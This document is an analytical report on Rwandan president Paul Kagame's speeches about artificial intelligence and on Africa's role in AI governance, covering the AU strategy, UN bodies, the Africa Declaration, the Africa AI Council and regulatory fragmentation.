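# Paul Kagame on Africa's place in global AI governance

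## Kagame's roles and the bodies that shape AI rules

Paul Kagame, the president of Rwanda, argued in speeches in 2025 and 2026 that African countries should build artificial intelligence (AI), make their rules for it compatible with one another and take part in international decisions about it. AI governance consists of the laws, standards, agreed principles and institutions that direct how people build and use the technology. Parliaments pass laws, governments negotiate treaties and declarations, specialists write technical standards, and a growing number of international panels and forums offer advice, with no single body in charge. African states have seats in some of these bodies and have been missing from others, and a seat in an advisory forum carries much less power than a vote on a law.

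### Kagame's posts beyond Rwanda

Kagame chaired the African Union (AU), the organisation of 55 African states, from 2018 to 2019. The chair rotates among heads of state each year, and his term ended five years before the AU adopted a policy on AI. *H.E. President Paul Kagame*, a biography from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, lists one current AU role for him, as champion for domestic health financing.

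Kagame's standing in African digital policy now rests mainly on Smart Africa, an alliance of African states that is separate from the AU. According to *Malabo, 27 June 2014* (2014), on his website, he hosted the first meeting of the alliance's board in June 2014, after seven heads of state had signed its manifesto. By November 2025, the board he chairs had 42 African heads of state, along with an AU commissioner, the head of ITU and members from companies and development partners, according to Smart Africa's own announcement of a new Africa AI Council, allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025).

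At the UN, Kagame co-chaired the Broadband Commission with the Mexican businessman Carlos Slim from 2010 until its work ended in 2025. ITU and UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, founded the commission with the two men to promote internet access, and it issued more than 70 policy recommendations. In July 2026 Kagame became co-chair of the AI for Good Global Commission, a forty-member advisory body at ITU, alongside Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce. In *Another Commission for Global AI Governance. How Can It Deliver for Africa?*, Jane Munga (2026) describes the new commission as building on the older one.

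These posts give Kagame an audience and some say over agendas, but not a vote on any other country's laws, a treaty or a technical standard. Where Rwanda has such a vote, it has it as an ordinary member state.

### The African Union's strategy

The main African policy text is the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which the AU's Executive Council adopted in Accra, Ghana, at its session of 18–19 July 2024. As Akana and King'ori note in *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy*, the council represents all 55 member states, so the strategy has the formal assent of the whole continent. Five years earlier, in 2019, an AU committee on communications had asked for a working group to study, among other things, a common African stance on AI. Smart Africa also played a part in the strategy, since the AU thanks one of its officials among the contributors.

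Most of the strategy's fifteen action areas concern building and using AI: adoption by governments and firms, applications in farming, health and education, start-ups, data and computing power, skills, research, and investment. Only a few concern rules. In those, the AU wants governance systems and regulation at national and regional level, ethical principles, technical standards for safety and security, and more African participation in global AI governance.

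The AU calls on each member state to write a national AI strategy, declare AI a national priority, raise money for it at home, train and keep specialists, and develop regulation for advanced systems. It asks governments to check first whether existing laws on matters such as personal data, consumer protection, competition and intellectual property can deal with harms from AI. They are then to look for gaps, which may include protection for gig workers and the approval of AI in medical devices. The AU also plans to develop model legislation that members can adapt.

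The strategy is not binding. The AU leaves member states with the "ultimate and critical responsibility" to "domesticate" it, meaning to turn it into national measures. Akana and King'ori expect it to guide countries that write their own rules. The AU can make binding law through treaties that states ratify, but this can take a long time. Its 2014 convention on cybersecurity and personal data came into force only in 2023. The nearest thing to a regulator in the AI strategy is a proposed regional ethics board, which would review applications from research groups that want to develop large new AI systems with significant effects on African societies. The board could only advise unless a treaty or national laws gave it further powers.

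The timetable runs from 2025 to 2030. Governance frameworks, national strategies and fundraising are scheduled for 2025 and 2026, followed by a review in 2027 and the start of the core projects in 2028. When the AU adopted the text, it counted six members with stand-alone AI strategies: Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal. A list by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, had 17 African countries with a national strategy in April 2026. The actual growth is smaller than the difference between the two counts, because the OECD includes some earlier texts that the AU had left out, such as Tunisia's of 2022 and Ghana's of 2023.

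The AU concedes that Africa has had "a limited representation and presence" in global decisions, and gives mainly practical reasons. Most meetings take place in cities in developed countries, travel is expensive, officials lack information about the events, and there are too few specialists to follow some of the technical discussion. African experts do appear at the centre of these forums, but the AU sees this as a sign of brain drain. It wants the AU Commission, the union's executive arm, to lead African participation, hold workshops to settle common positions before major events, train diplomats and use the AU's seat in the G20 group of large economies. It also wants member states to bid to host global AI events.

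### The UN Scientific Panel and the UN Dialogue

In September 2024 UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy. Its AI commitments, which ITU reproduces in *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity*, include creating a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, an expert group the UN formed in 2023, recommended both that same month in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). The UN General Assembly set out their mandates in *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), a resolution it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025.

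The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Scientific Panel) has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The UN Secretary-General recommends them after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them with regard to geographical and gender balance. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. The members assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI and publish one summary report a year, with shorter thematic briefs if they see a need. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel may present evidence of a danger but may not prescribe what governments should do about it. In its preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026, the panel warned that the opportunity for effective global governance may not last long, according to UN News on allAfrica (2026).

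The Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the UN Dialogue) is a yearly meeting of up to two days that alternates between Geneva and New York. All governments may attend, and companies, researchers and civil society groups may take part. Its topics include safety, human rights, human oversight, the compatibility of different countries' rules and the gaps in skills and computing power between rich and poor countries. Two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, write a summary of each meeting. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* points out that governments do not negotiate this summary, which reduces its political weight, and that the UN Dialogue cannot produce binding results.

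The second session will meet in New York in May 2027, according to ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026). Its co-chairs are to hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. An agreement would come closer to rule-making than anything else in either mandate, but it would feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact and further talks. At that review, in the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027, governments may also decide whether the two bodies continue on their present terms.

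Governments agreed to less than the expert group had proposed. The group wanted two dialogue sessions a year, where states could voluntarily share information about AI incidents that their own agencies could not handle, and ad hoc reports from the scientists whenever new risks appeared. The resolution sets one session a year and does not cover incidents. Military AI is outside the scope of both bodies. The resolution also provides no new UN money for them and encourages donors to pay for the travel of participants from developing countries, so removing one of the obstacles that the AU had identified now depends on voluntary contributions.

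### Bodies that make rules

Rule-making means deciding the content of laws, standards or agreed principles, not just discussing or advising on them. National legislatures have the most direct power to do this, and every African state has that power within its own borders, but few have used it on AI. Munga names Nigeria, which is developing an AI law, as one of the first movers, and Kenya has a proposed AI bill of 2026. Data protection is further along. iAfrica puts the number of African countries with data protection laws at around 45, of which 39 have a working authority. Le360 reports in *Africa’s AI ambitions outpace regulation, new global index warns* (2026) that 79.5% of the AI governance indicators for Africa in the 2026 Global Index on Responsible AI had no legal framework behind them.

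The European Union's AI Act of 2024 also applies to foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU. An African firm with European customers therefore has to follow rules that no African government voted on. iAfrica cites an estimate of €193,000 to €330,000 for the initial cost of compliance. Many firms would pay far less, since the heaviest duties apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

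Delegates at a conference agree on a treaty's wording, and the treaty then binds only the states that ratify it. The Council of Europe, an organisation of European states concerned with human rights, drafted a convention on AI this way between 2022 and 2024. Countries outside Europe may join, but those that join later accept a text that others negotiated.

Technical standards are usually voluntary, but suppliers can hardly avoid them once a law or a large customer requires them. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI counted 117 AI-related standards across ITU and three other organisations by mid-2024, up from 3 in 2018. One of the other three is ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, whose members are national standards bodies. African countries make up a quarter of the ISO member countries engaged in AI standards work, according to African Business' *Africa stakes its claim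 in global AI governance*. That is close to Africa's share of UN membership and is the best evidence of African presence in a rule-making body, although a count of countries doesn't show who drafts the texts. The commission that Kagame co-chairs has an advisory role at ITU, separate from ITU's standard-setting.

### African absence from earlier initiatives

The figure writers on this subject cite most often comes from the same advisory body. In 2024 it checked which of the 193 UN member states were party to each of seven non-UN AI governance initiatives from 2019 to 2024. Seven countries were party to all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Another 118 were party to none.

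| UN regional group | Members | Party to none of the seven |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 48 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 |

Africa had the highest rate of absence, at 89%. Rwanda was one of the six exceptions because it had signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI safety from a summit Britain hosted in November 2023.

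The advisory body counted a country as a party only if it had endorsed the text in question; membership of the AU or the EU was not enough. It left out regional initiatives and UN texts such as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which UNESCO's member states, including African ones, adopted unanimously. Some of the seven initiatives came from groups that most countries cannot join, such as the G7 and the G20. Only one, the drafting group for the Council of Europe's convention, was writing binding law; the rest produced principles and declarations. The count is therefore good evidence that African governments were not involved in shaping early principles, but much weaker evidence about their part in binding rules, of which there were few.

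The figure of 118 is also two years old. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) still gives it as the current number, although the sample ends with a ministerial declaration from Seoul in May 2024. The paper adds a newer figure from the Global Index for AI Safety 2025, which found that only 6 of 40 countries surveyed had signed all five of what the index treats as the key international declarations and initiatives on AI safety. The newer figure measures complete participation within a small sample, so it can't be compared with 118 to show whether African absence has risen or fallen.

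More recent accounts of particular forums are consistent with the 2024 count. In July 2026, Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* still described the region as largely excluded from multilateral governance initiatives. Only two African heads of state, those of Mauritius and Seychelles, took part in the AI Impact Summit in India earlier that year, according to CIPESA's *India AI Impact Summit*. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) lists Kenya as the only African member of the international network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test AI models. It also proposes a separate track at future summits for countries that lead in AI. Its provisional list of fifteen countries and the European Union includes no African state.

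## What Kagame has said about Africa and AI rules

Kagame's three main speeches on AI are short, and each deals mostly with investment. He gave them at the Global AI Summit on Africa in Kigali on 3 April 2025, at the Transform Africa Summit in Conakry, Guinea, on 12 November 2025, and at the AI for Good Summit in Geneva on 8 July 2026. He wants African countries to build and use AI, and he treats rules mainly as a condition for doing so. He made his most direct statements about who should decide the rules in a single week in September 2023.

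### Kigali, Conakry and Geneva

In Kigali, Kagame credited AI with higher productivity, better-informed decisions and fewer human errors, but regretted that geopolitical competition was overshadowing its rise. He said that technological development was "concentrated in a few countries" and that Africa must not play catch-up again but had to "adapt, cooperate and compete". He asked for investment in digital infrastructure, because nobody can deploy AI without reliable power and fast internet, and in a workforce with its own data scientists, engineers and cybersecurity experts. He also asked for investment in faster continental integration, which he called crucial for harmonising Africa's AI governance frameworks and for raising money together.

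Kagame's clearest statement about African rules concerns harmonising them, and his reason is commercial. Entrepreneurs complain that they cannot easily scale up their products, and Kagame named Africa's "regulatory fragmentation" as a big reason. A firm with a medical AI tool approved in Rwanda, for example, may have to seek approval again in each neighbouring country. Harmonisation in this sense concerns trade within Africa. It would not give African governments a part in drafting European law or an ISO standard, although a larger common market might make foreign suppliers pay more attention to those governments.

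In Conakry Kagame focused more on what AI should be used for. He said success would depend on which problems Africans applied it to as well as how quickly they deployed it, and he expected the largest gains from uses that fit African conditions and development needs. For Rwanda he mentioned healthcare, education and agriculture. He also mentioned a 5% contribution from AI to the country's GDP, without giving a date or source. He thought an "investment deficit" in infrastructure, skills and regulatory frameworks was slowing Africa down. His complaint that Africa has too few rules is compatible with his earlier complaint in Kigali that African rules differ, since the few countries that do legislate may end up with incompatible laws.

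In Kigali, Kagame wanted Africa to "go back to the drawing board" and lay a foundation of connectivity. In Geneva fifteen months later, he said that connectivity had always been the top priority but that "now, we have to pivot" to investing in AI. He added computing power to the infrastructure he listed, kept skills as his second priority, and replaced integration with accountability. On accountability, he said only that AI governance structures "should build trust and transparency, not further divide us". He also said Africans were "no longer satisfied to be passive consumers of technology" and wanted to build and deploy it at scale.

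Kagame did mention making AI and governing it together in one sentence of his Geneva speech: "We must be intentional about designing, funding and governing A.I." It is unclear who "we" refers to. The previous sentence, about not lagging behind, suggests Africans, but Kagame was speaking to an international audience and had earlier used "we" to mean the whole audience.

Kagame did not mention the AU strategy in any of the three speeches, although the AU had adopted it less than nine months before the Kigali summit. He also did not ask for African seats in rule-making bodies. In Kigali he thanked the AU, Smart Africa and ITU for championing the new Africa AI Council. In Geneva he mentioned the council again and announced the launch of the AI for Good Commission.

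### What he said in September 2023

On 15 September 2023, in Havana, Kagame told the Group of 77 and China, a coalition of developing countries, that the world was only beginning to put in place "a comprehensive framework to regulate this new technology", referring to AI. He also wanted to change the narrative that developing countries "cannot be part of global solutions", and he called the group's share of the world's population, more than 80%, a comparative advantage. At that point he was talking about cooperation among developing countries in general, and he did not explicitly connect it with AI regulation.

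Two days later, at SDG Digital, a New York event on technology and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, Kagame called for "a collective and coordinated approach to A.I. governance frameworks, which protect everyone, everywhere". ITU's *Rwandan President addresses SDG Digital* has nearly the same wording. His New York proposal went further than the Kigali speech, in which he wanted to harmonise only Africa's frameworks. He added that such an approach was "well within our means", but did not name a body to develop it.

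Kagame (2023) came closest to asking for seats in *Address by President Paul Kagame*, his 20 September speech to the UN General Assembly. He said that Africa urgently needed full representation in the "bodies where decisions concerning our future are made", and that it was just as urgent for Africa to be ready to "speak with one voice". The address covered debt, climate finance, armed conflict and migration, but did not mention AI. Kagame has not applied this argument to AI in his main AI speeches, though it is reasonable to count AI among the decisions that concern Africa's future.

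Kagame's other appearances add little on this point. At the 2023 Transform Africa Summit in Victoria Falls, Zimbabwe, he urged Africans to embrace AI quickly and "make it work for us", but did not mention global rules. The foreign minister delivered Rwanda's General Assembly statement in 2025 (Nduhungirehe, 2025, *Remarks by Minister Olivier J.P. Nduhungirehe, 80th Session of UNGA*). CIPESA counted two African heads of state at the 2026 AI summit in India, and Kagame was not one of them. At the Africa CEO Forum in Kigali in May 2026, he spoke at length about Africa's weak position in the world, but the two reports of that conversation in KT Press, a Rwandan news site, include no remarks by him on AI.

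### From building AI to shaping its rules

Taken together, the speeches support a fairly strong argument. In Victoria Falls Kagame said that Africa had "the most to gain" from AI because the technology could narrow the productivity gap between African firms and their competitors elsewhere. This gain is not automatic, because a few countries do most AI development and their rivalries distract them from what it could do for poorer countries. The most valuable uses are those that fit African needs, so Africa needs its own specialists, who need power, connectivity and compute. Because all of this is expensive, African countries should raise money jointly and make their rules compatible, so that a product developed in one country can be sold in the others. Outsiders have a reason to help pay, because by 2050 Africa will have the world's largest workforce. In Geneva Kagame called investment in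 young Africans working on AI "a win-win for everyone".

Kagame states those steps himself, though not all in one place. The step from building AI to having a say in its rules is a reconstruction, which would run roughly as follows. Governments with AI companies, engineers and data centres at home understand the technology better and can tell which proposed rules would work. They also have something to offer or withhold in a negotiation, whereas a country that only buys finished systems mostly has to accept the sellers' terms.

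Kagame argued along the same lines about minerals at the Africa CEO Forum. According to *At Africa CEO Forum, Kagame Says Africa Must Stop Waiting for Permission* (Mwasa, 2026), he said that foreign powers were fighting over critical minerals while Africa, which has many of them, was "silent or losing most of it cheaply". He wanted Africans to "come together" and be "able to say no". In *It Is Up To Us To Raise Ourselves* (Gasana, 2026), he also complains that many outsiders have told Africans what to do, and wants Africans to "shape what we are doing for ourselves". If he thinks about AI in the same way, he expects influence to come from bargaining power, which Africans would gain by having an industry and acting together.

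Kagame points to the workforce of 2050, but parliaments and standards bodies are writing rules now. If Africa builds first and negotiates later, others may already have settled most of what the rules contain. The EU's AI Act would bind foreign companies that want European customers even if the EU had no AI industry, so a large African market with common rules could also have some influence before it had many AI developers of its own. Harmonisation would then matter more to Kagame's case than he has suggested, since he has defended it only as a help to entrepreneurs and fundraising.

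The 2023 speeches also support the argument that people who bear a technology's risks should help decide its rules, whatever their industrial strength. In Havana Kagame said that unchecked AI would do more harm in the developing world, and at the General Assembly he asked for cooperation that gives "equal weight to everyone's needs and priorities". On that view, African governments should have seats today. This argument and the one based on industrial strength can support each other, but they lead to different priorities for a government with little money and few specialists. In 2025 and 2026 Kagame put nearly all his emphasis on building.

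### Statements by others

Lerato Mataboge, the AU's commissioner for infrastructure and energy, not Kagame, made the explicit call at his summit for a role in making AI rules. The New Times, a Kigali newspaper, quotes her as saying that the AU wants "coordinated and proactive African participation in defining the rules that will govern AI". She also asked for a fair distribution of AI resources and more balanced global governance. She was speaking for the AU, whose strategy already called for more African participation.

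The phrase "standard-maker, not standard-taker" comes from the summit's advance publicity. ITWeb Africa's *Africa to shape its own AI future at Kigali Summit* (2025) gives it as the aim of the event, which Rwanda's technology ministry and its Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution hosted with the World Economic Forum. Since Kagame's government was among the hosts, the phrase is decent evidence of what Rwandan officials wanted from the meeting. The article also quotes Kagame, who called the summit a chance to balance development priorities with "strategic positioning in this transformative industry". His statement is about a position in the industry and does not mention standards.

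*Key takeaways from the Global AI Summit on Africa* (Ochieng, 2025), from the UN Development Programme, quotes Kagame as telling the opening session that Africa "must not be just a market for AI but an active player", and says he added that this requires strong infrastructure, trained people and inclusive AI. The official transcript of his speech does not contain these words. Infrastructure and training match his first two priorities in the speech, but he then spoke of integration and harmonised rules rather than "inclusive AI". The quotation may be a loose paraphrase, or he may have said it elsewhere at the summit. His line in Geneva about passive consumers is a safer source for the same idea.

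Rwanda's prime minister, Justin Nsengiyumva, drew a similar contrast in September 2026. *A Market, Not a Participant* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that he set out three questions for judging whether a country really participates in the AI economy. The idea evidently has support in the Rwandan government, which is a good reason to attribute each statement carefully to the official who made it.

Smaller changes in reporting can matter too. The New Times quotes Kagame as saying that Africa must "adopt, cooperate, and compete", but the transcript has "adapt", which could as easily mean changing laws, schools and firms to cope with AI as taking it up. The newspaper also reports that he called the lack of a unified regulatory framework a barrier to AI adoption, when he actually said that fragmented regulation keeps entrepreneurs from scaling up. After the Geneva launch, KT Press' *I Thought I Needed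 a Break* said Rwanda's part in the new commission reflected an ambition for African countries to help shape the global conversation on AI. This is the reporter's interpretation. Kagame explained that he took the post because, although he had thought he needed a break, he found this "a very good task to carry out".

### Rivalry between the powers

In both Kigali and Geneva, Kagame objected to geopolitical competition over AI, mainly because, he says, it takes attention away from development. He does not name the rivals, propose that they agree on limits, or say whether African countries should align with one of them or buy technology from all. He also wants Africa to compete. The two positions can be compatible, since companies can compete for customers while governments cooperate, but he has not explained which kinds of competition he would accept.

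At the Africa CEO Forum he was more combative, but he also saw some use in the pressure. He said Africa was "being reminded to wake up", and Gasana quotes him as adding that such pressures "force us to look within". He also discussed American sanctions on Rwanda's army over the war in eastern Congo, and described the sanctions as powerful countries beating whomever they want. His complaints about unequal power therefore concern his own government's disputes as well as Africa's position. Other African governments may share the complaint without taking his side in the conflict.

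### Rules and risks he has left open

Beyond compatibility, trust and transparency, Kagame has said very little about the content of the rules he wants. "Harmonised" frameworks could mean a single African law, national laws based on an AU model, or an agreement to accept one another's approvals. Accountability could mean that developers pay for harm, that outside auditors test their systems, or that governments publish how they use AI. He has not chosen among these or said which rules should be binding. At the launch of the Geneva commission, according to paulkagame.rw, he said its mission was to make sure that AI "does not widen existing divisions". In the conversation that followed, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), he spoke of harnessing AI "through industry, through policymaking" and insisted that neither the public nor the private sector could do this alone. Governments with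 very different AI laws could agree on these aims.

Kagame's statements about risk vary a good deal. Those in the table come from his speeches, except the July 2025 remark, which comes from a report in allAfrica's *Rwanda* on a Broadband Commission meeting.

| Date and place | What Kagame said about risk |
|---|---|
| 2023, Victoria Falls | The effect on existing jobs and the safety concerns are "still unclear" |
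| September 2023, Havana | AI "left unchecked" can have "drastic consequences on safety and privacy", more so in the developing world |
| April 2025, Kigali | There is a lot of uncertainty, especially about privacy and safety |
| July 2025, Broadband Commission | AI brings "both promise and risk" and could widen gaps without deliberate action |
| November 2025, Conakry | Some of the uncertainty about work, privacy and safety is "completely unjustified", and some is "just fear of the unknown" |
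| July 2026, Geneva | Many answers are still missing, but "we must remain optimistic" |

Kagame expressed the most concern about AI's risks in Havana and the least in Conakry. In Havana he had "no doubt" that unregulated AI could do serious damage. In Conakry he described part of the uncertainty about AI as unjustified and part as mere fear, and did not say that any of it might be well founded. He also assured his audience there that science and technology are "not here to replace anyone", although in Victoria Falls he had said that the effect on jobs was unclear. The occasion may partly explain the difference, since the Conakry summit existed to promote digital investment. The Geneva speech, with its open questions, is closer to his earlier caution, so the six statements do not show a steady move towards dismissing the risks.

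None of these speeches deals with the most severe risks that researchers discuss, such as losing control of advanced AI systems or the use of AI to make biological weapons. Kagame has not said whether governments should be able to stop the release of a dangerous model, or what an African country should do about one developed abroad. The speeches were short and about development, so this omission doesn't mean he thinks these dangers are unreal. But they don't indicate how he would vote on a treaty restricting frontier AI, meaning the most capable models.

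Kagame gave his most specific warning at the end of the Kigali speech, in remarks he seems to have improvised in reply to earlier speakers. He said that people should drive AI and should not let it drive their politics, diplomacy and cooperation. Involving AI too much in politics would be "a dangerous place", he said, and while something good might come of it, so might "terrible things". His words could refer to manipulated elections, officials who leave decisions to machines, or AI rivalry taking over diplomacy. He does support some government uses of AI. In Geneva he praised Rwanda's Health Intelligence Centre, which uses AI to predict disease outbreaks, because it "allows us to make better policy decisions". He has not yet said where he would draw the line between acceptable uses like this and too much AI in politics.

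## Whether Africa can speak with one voice on AI

Kagame's call for integration assumes that 55 governments with very different incomes, laws and foreign partners can act together on AI. Most of them have signed a joint declaration, and Smart Africa has set up a council to coordinate their work. But they still write their laws separately and compete for the same data centres and investors.

### The case for acting together

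A software company spends much of its money before it has any customers, so it needs a large market, and few African countries are large enough alone. AU Commission chair Mahmoud Ali Youssouf made the same commercial argument as Kagame at the Kigali summit. According to CIPESA's *Why It’s Not Yet Uhuru for Artificial Intelligence in Africa*, he asked for harmonised regulation so that firms could trade and invest in AI across borders.

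Governments can also share computing resources. Africa has less than 1% of the world's data centre capacity, and only 5% of its AI specialists can get the compute they need, according to Munga. A small country may be unable to pay for a supercomputer or use it fully, but several could share one. For this reason, the OECD's *AI governance in Africa*, which draws on a March 2026 workshop in Nairobi with officials from 12 African countries, recommends regional coordination, particularly on compute, technical standards and data sharing.

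In negotiations, a group of states can refuse terms that a single state would have to accept. Research ICT Africa argues that without a binding common framework based on the AU strategy, African governments will keep dealing individually with the dominant regulatory blocs. Spiniello (2026) notes in *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?* that the EU's weight comes from the value of its market. Africa's AI market is still small, at 2.5% of the global total, according to an estimate from the mobile industry's association cited by the South African newspaper Cape Argus (2026). A united Africa would be a more important customer than any one of its members, but the largest AI companies would not yet change their products to keep it.

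### How separate rules raise costs

To see how regulatory fragmentation works, suppose a Rwandan firm has built an AI tool that checks chest X-rays for tuberculosis and wants to sell it in ten African countries. Each country has its own medical regulator and data protection authority, and none accepts another country's decisions. The costs below are invented.

| First-year cost | Ten separate sets of rules | One set of rules for all ten |
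|---|---|---|
| Medical approval | 10 × $30,000 = $300,000 | $30,000 |
| Data protection registration and legal advice | 10 × $10,000 = $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Storage of patient records | 10 × $20,000 = $200,000 | $80,000 at one shared site |
| Total | $600,000 | $120,000 |

The firm also loses time. If each approval takes nine months and its staff can handle two applications at once, it needs almost four years to reach all ten countries. By then it will have improved the tool, and some regulators may want to review the new version from the beginning. If a country bans the export of patient records, the firm may be unable to retrain its model on them, so the tool may work less well for patients there.

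The harm is greatest in the smallest markets. If the firm expects sales of $40,000 in a country that costs $60,000 to enter, it will stay out. Hospitals there will have to do without or buy from a large foreign supplier that can absorb the cost.

Large companies complain about fragmentation too. At a forum on African data governance, Kojo Boakye of Meta, the owner of Facebook, said it was difficult to work under many different data protection laws and asked for more harmonisation through the AU's data policy, according to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #56 Shaping Africas Digital Future a Forum on Data Governance*. He also warned against over-regulation, and Meta would benefit from uniform, light rules. CIPESA's *Why Data and AI Governance Are Central to Africa’s Digital Trade Ambitions* lists fragmentation among the obstacles to African digital trade, along with poor infrastructure and bureaucracy.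 Africa exported $41.3 billion of digitally delivered services in 2024, about 1% of the world total, but that figure doesn't show how much of the shortfall is due to incompatible rules.

Harmonisation can also weaken oversight, because if ten countries accept one another's approvals, a firm can apply to the least demanding regulator and sell in all ten. Each government therefore has to trust the others' enforcement, which is often weak. In allAfrica's *AI Regulation in Africa* (2026), the legal scholars Kinfe Yilma and Grace Mutung'u point out that many African countries have passed data protection laws but have either not set up an oversight body or not given it enough money to work.

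### What governments agreed to in the Africa Declaration

Delegates at the Kigali summit issued the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence on 4 April 2025. It has the widest support of any African AI text apart from the AU strategy. The version in AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists 52 states, the AU and Smart Africa as signatories. The only AU members missing from the list are DR Congo, Tanzania and the Sahrawi Republic, whose territory Morocco claims.

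Published counts of the declaration's signatories differ. *AI is not Africa's savior* (Chinasa Okolo, 2025) gives 49 states. The organisers' release, *Historic Declaration On Artificial Intelligence Launched At Global AI Summit On Africa* (Omilana, 2025), gives 54 signatories, including the AU. That matches the list of signatories, so Okolo's figure is probably too low.

The declaration has three guiding principles. African AI should respect sovereignty and the continent's diversity, and benefit all its communities. Safeguards should prevent harm and protect privacy, human rights and the environment, and AI systems should be transparent and explainable. Governments and companies should work together to invest in African capabilities.

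On governance, the signatories "support" national AI policies that follow the AU strategy and a continental platform for sharing knowledge about regulation. They will also "promote" regional cooperation, including common arrangements for moving data across borders. None of this would help the firm with the X-ray tool yet, because no government has agreed to accept another's approval. The regulatory sandbox promised in the section on markets might help more. It would let firms try out products under a regulator's supervision within the African Continental Free Trade Area. If several countries' regulators took part, they could assess the tool together.

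The signatories also endorsed two new institutions, the Africa AI Council and an African scientific panel that would study the risks and effects of AI on the continent. The panel would be separate from the UN Scientific Panel.

The declaration that ministers and officials signed is a political promise. It has no clauses on ratification, deadlines or penalties, and a government that ignores it breaks no law. The signatories expect the Council to help shape Africa's position in the "global AI economy". That task is vaguer and more commercial than negotiating international AI rules as a bloc, which they did not commit to do.

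### The Africa AI Council

Smart Africa announced the Council in February 2025 and planned to present its 15 members at the Kigali summit, according to TechAfrica News (2025). At the summit, Smart Africa's steering committee, which the AU Commission and ITU co-chair, only endorsed the idea. Nominations stayed open until 12 September, iAfrica reported. Smart Africa's board, which Kagame chairs, formally established the Council that November.

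Smart Africa, the AU Commission and ITU chose the Council's members from more than 400 applications. According to Smart Africa's announcement on allAfrica, seven are the digital ministers of Algeria, Chad, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Togo and Zimbabwe. The other eight include academics, a media executive, an AI entrepreneur, and senior staff of the Gates Foundation, Google, Microsoft and the telecoms group Orange. The companies bring expertise, but common African rules would apply to them too. The other 48 AU members, including Egypt, Ethiopia, Morocco and South Africa, have no minister on the Council.

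The Council's mandate is to make recommendations. It has six working groups, on infrastructure, data, talent, markets, investment and governance. It first met in person in Barcelona in March 2026, alongside a mobile industry fair. Wolfenden (2026), in *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council's First In-Person Meeting*, reports that a Smart Africa official described progress on coordinated policy, training and partnerships, but mentions no recommendation or common position.

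On 1 December 2026, Smart Africa and the Digital Impact Alliance, its partner in an existing data policy network, launched the AI Leaders Collective to support the working groups. Officials, researchers, companies and other specialists will share what has worked and meet in short sprints, each on one question from a working group. According to Africapreneurs' *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective* (2026), the launch announcement gives no dates for the first sprints and does not explain how the organisers will choose participants. The collective could help the Council produce something specific, such as a model approval procedure for medical AI, but governments would still have to adopt it.

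*Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025) proposed a larger role for the Council in speaking for Africa. The Council would convene an expert group to agree on a regional stance on AI safety and represent the Council in international forums. A permanent task force would then check whether AI models used in Africa meet safety standards. None of the six working groups focuses on safety, although the governance group could take it up. Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo expected the Council to avoid positions that favour heavy regulation because it emphasises innovation.

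### The $60 billion fund

The signatories in Kigali also promised an Africa AI Fund of $60 billion, from public, private and philanthropic sources, for infrastructure, companies, training and research. The New Times reported that Crystal Rugege, whose centre organised the summit, spoke more cautiously of ambitions to raise the money. In January 2026 the fund still had no formula for dividing contributions among governments, development banks and investors, and no public timetable, according to News Ghana's *Africa’s US$60 Billion AI Dream Confronts Governance Reality* (2026). Munga wrote in July that the fund was "yet to take off".

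Many of the governments that would contribute are short of money. News Ghana, citing African Development Bank figures, reports that public debt averaged 66% of GDP in 2024 and that more than 20 countries were in debt distress or at high risk of it. The bank also estimates that Africa falls $68 billion to $100 billion short of its infrastructure needs each year. Even a full $60 billion would cover less than one year's shortfall. AI also needs much of the same electricity and internet access as the rest of the economy.

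Smaller funds may start sooner than the continental one. In February 2026 the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme announced an initiative to raise up to $10 billion for AI by 2035, according to Developing Telecoms' *African AI initiative seeks to mobilise up to US$10 billion by 2035* (2026). The bank has experience of raising and lending money, which the continental fund lacks. iAfrica reports that the East African Community, a regional bloc, has adopted a declaration on its own AI fund. But several separate funds would give African governments less bargaining power with suppliers of chips and data centres than one large buyer would.

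### Separate laws and competition for investment

Nigeria, Kenya and Ethiopia have drafted AI laws, and Morocco and Egypt are considering them. Kenya's bill would create an AI commissioner and an advisory committee. Yilma and Mutung'u note that the Kenyan and Ethiopian drafts both copy the EU's method, which bans some uses of AI and sets requirements for others according to their risk. If more countries do the same, African rules could become fairly compatible without any agreement among African countries. That might satisfy the firm with the X-ray tool, but Africa would be following European rules more closely, and Yilma and Mutung'u doubt that those rules suit countries whose regulators have few staff.

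Even this convergence is uncertain. Kenyans disagree over whether to adopt a centralised system of risk classes like the EU's or something more flexible, according to Vellum's *The AI Scramble*. Data policy is a discouraging precedent. *Cross-border data flows in Africa* (Musoni, Karkare and Teevan, 2024) found that national agendas in Senegal, Nigeria and Mozambique did not match the AU's data strategy.

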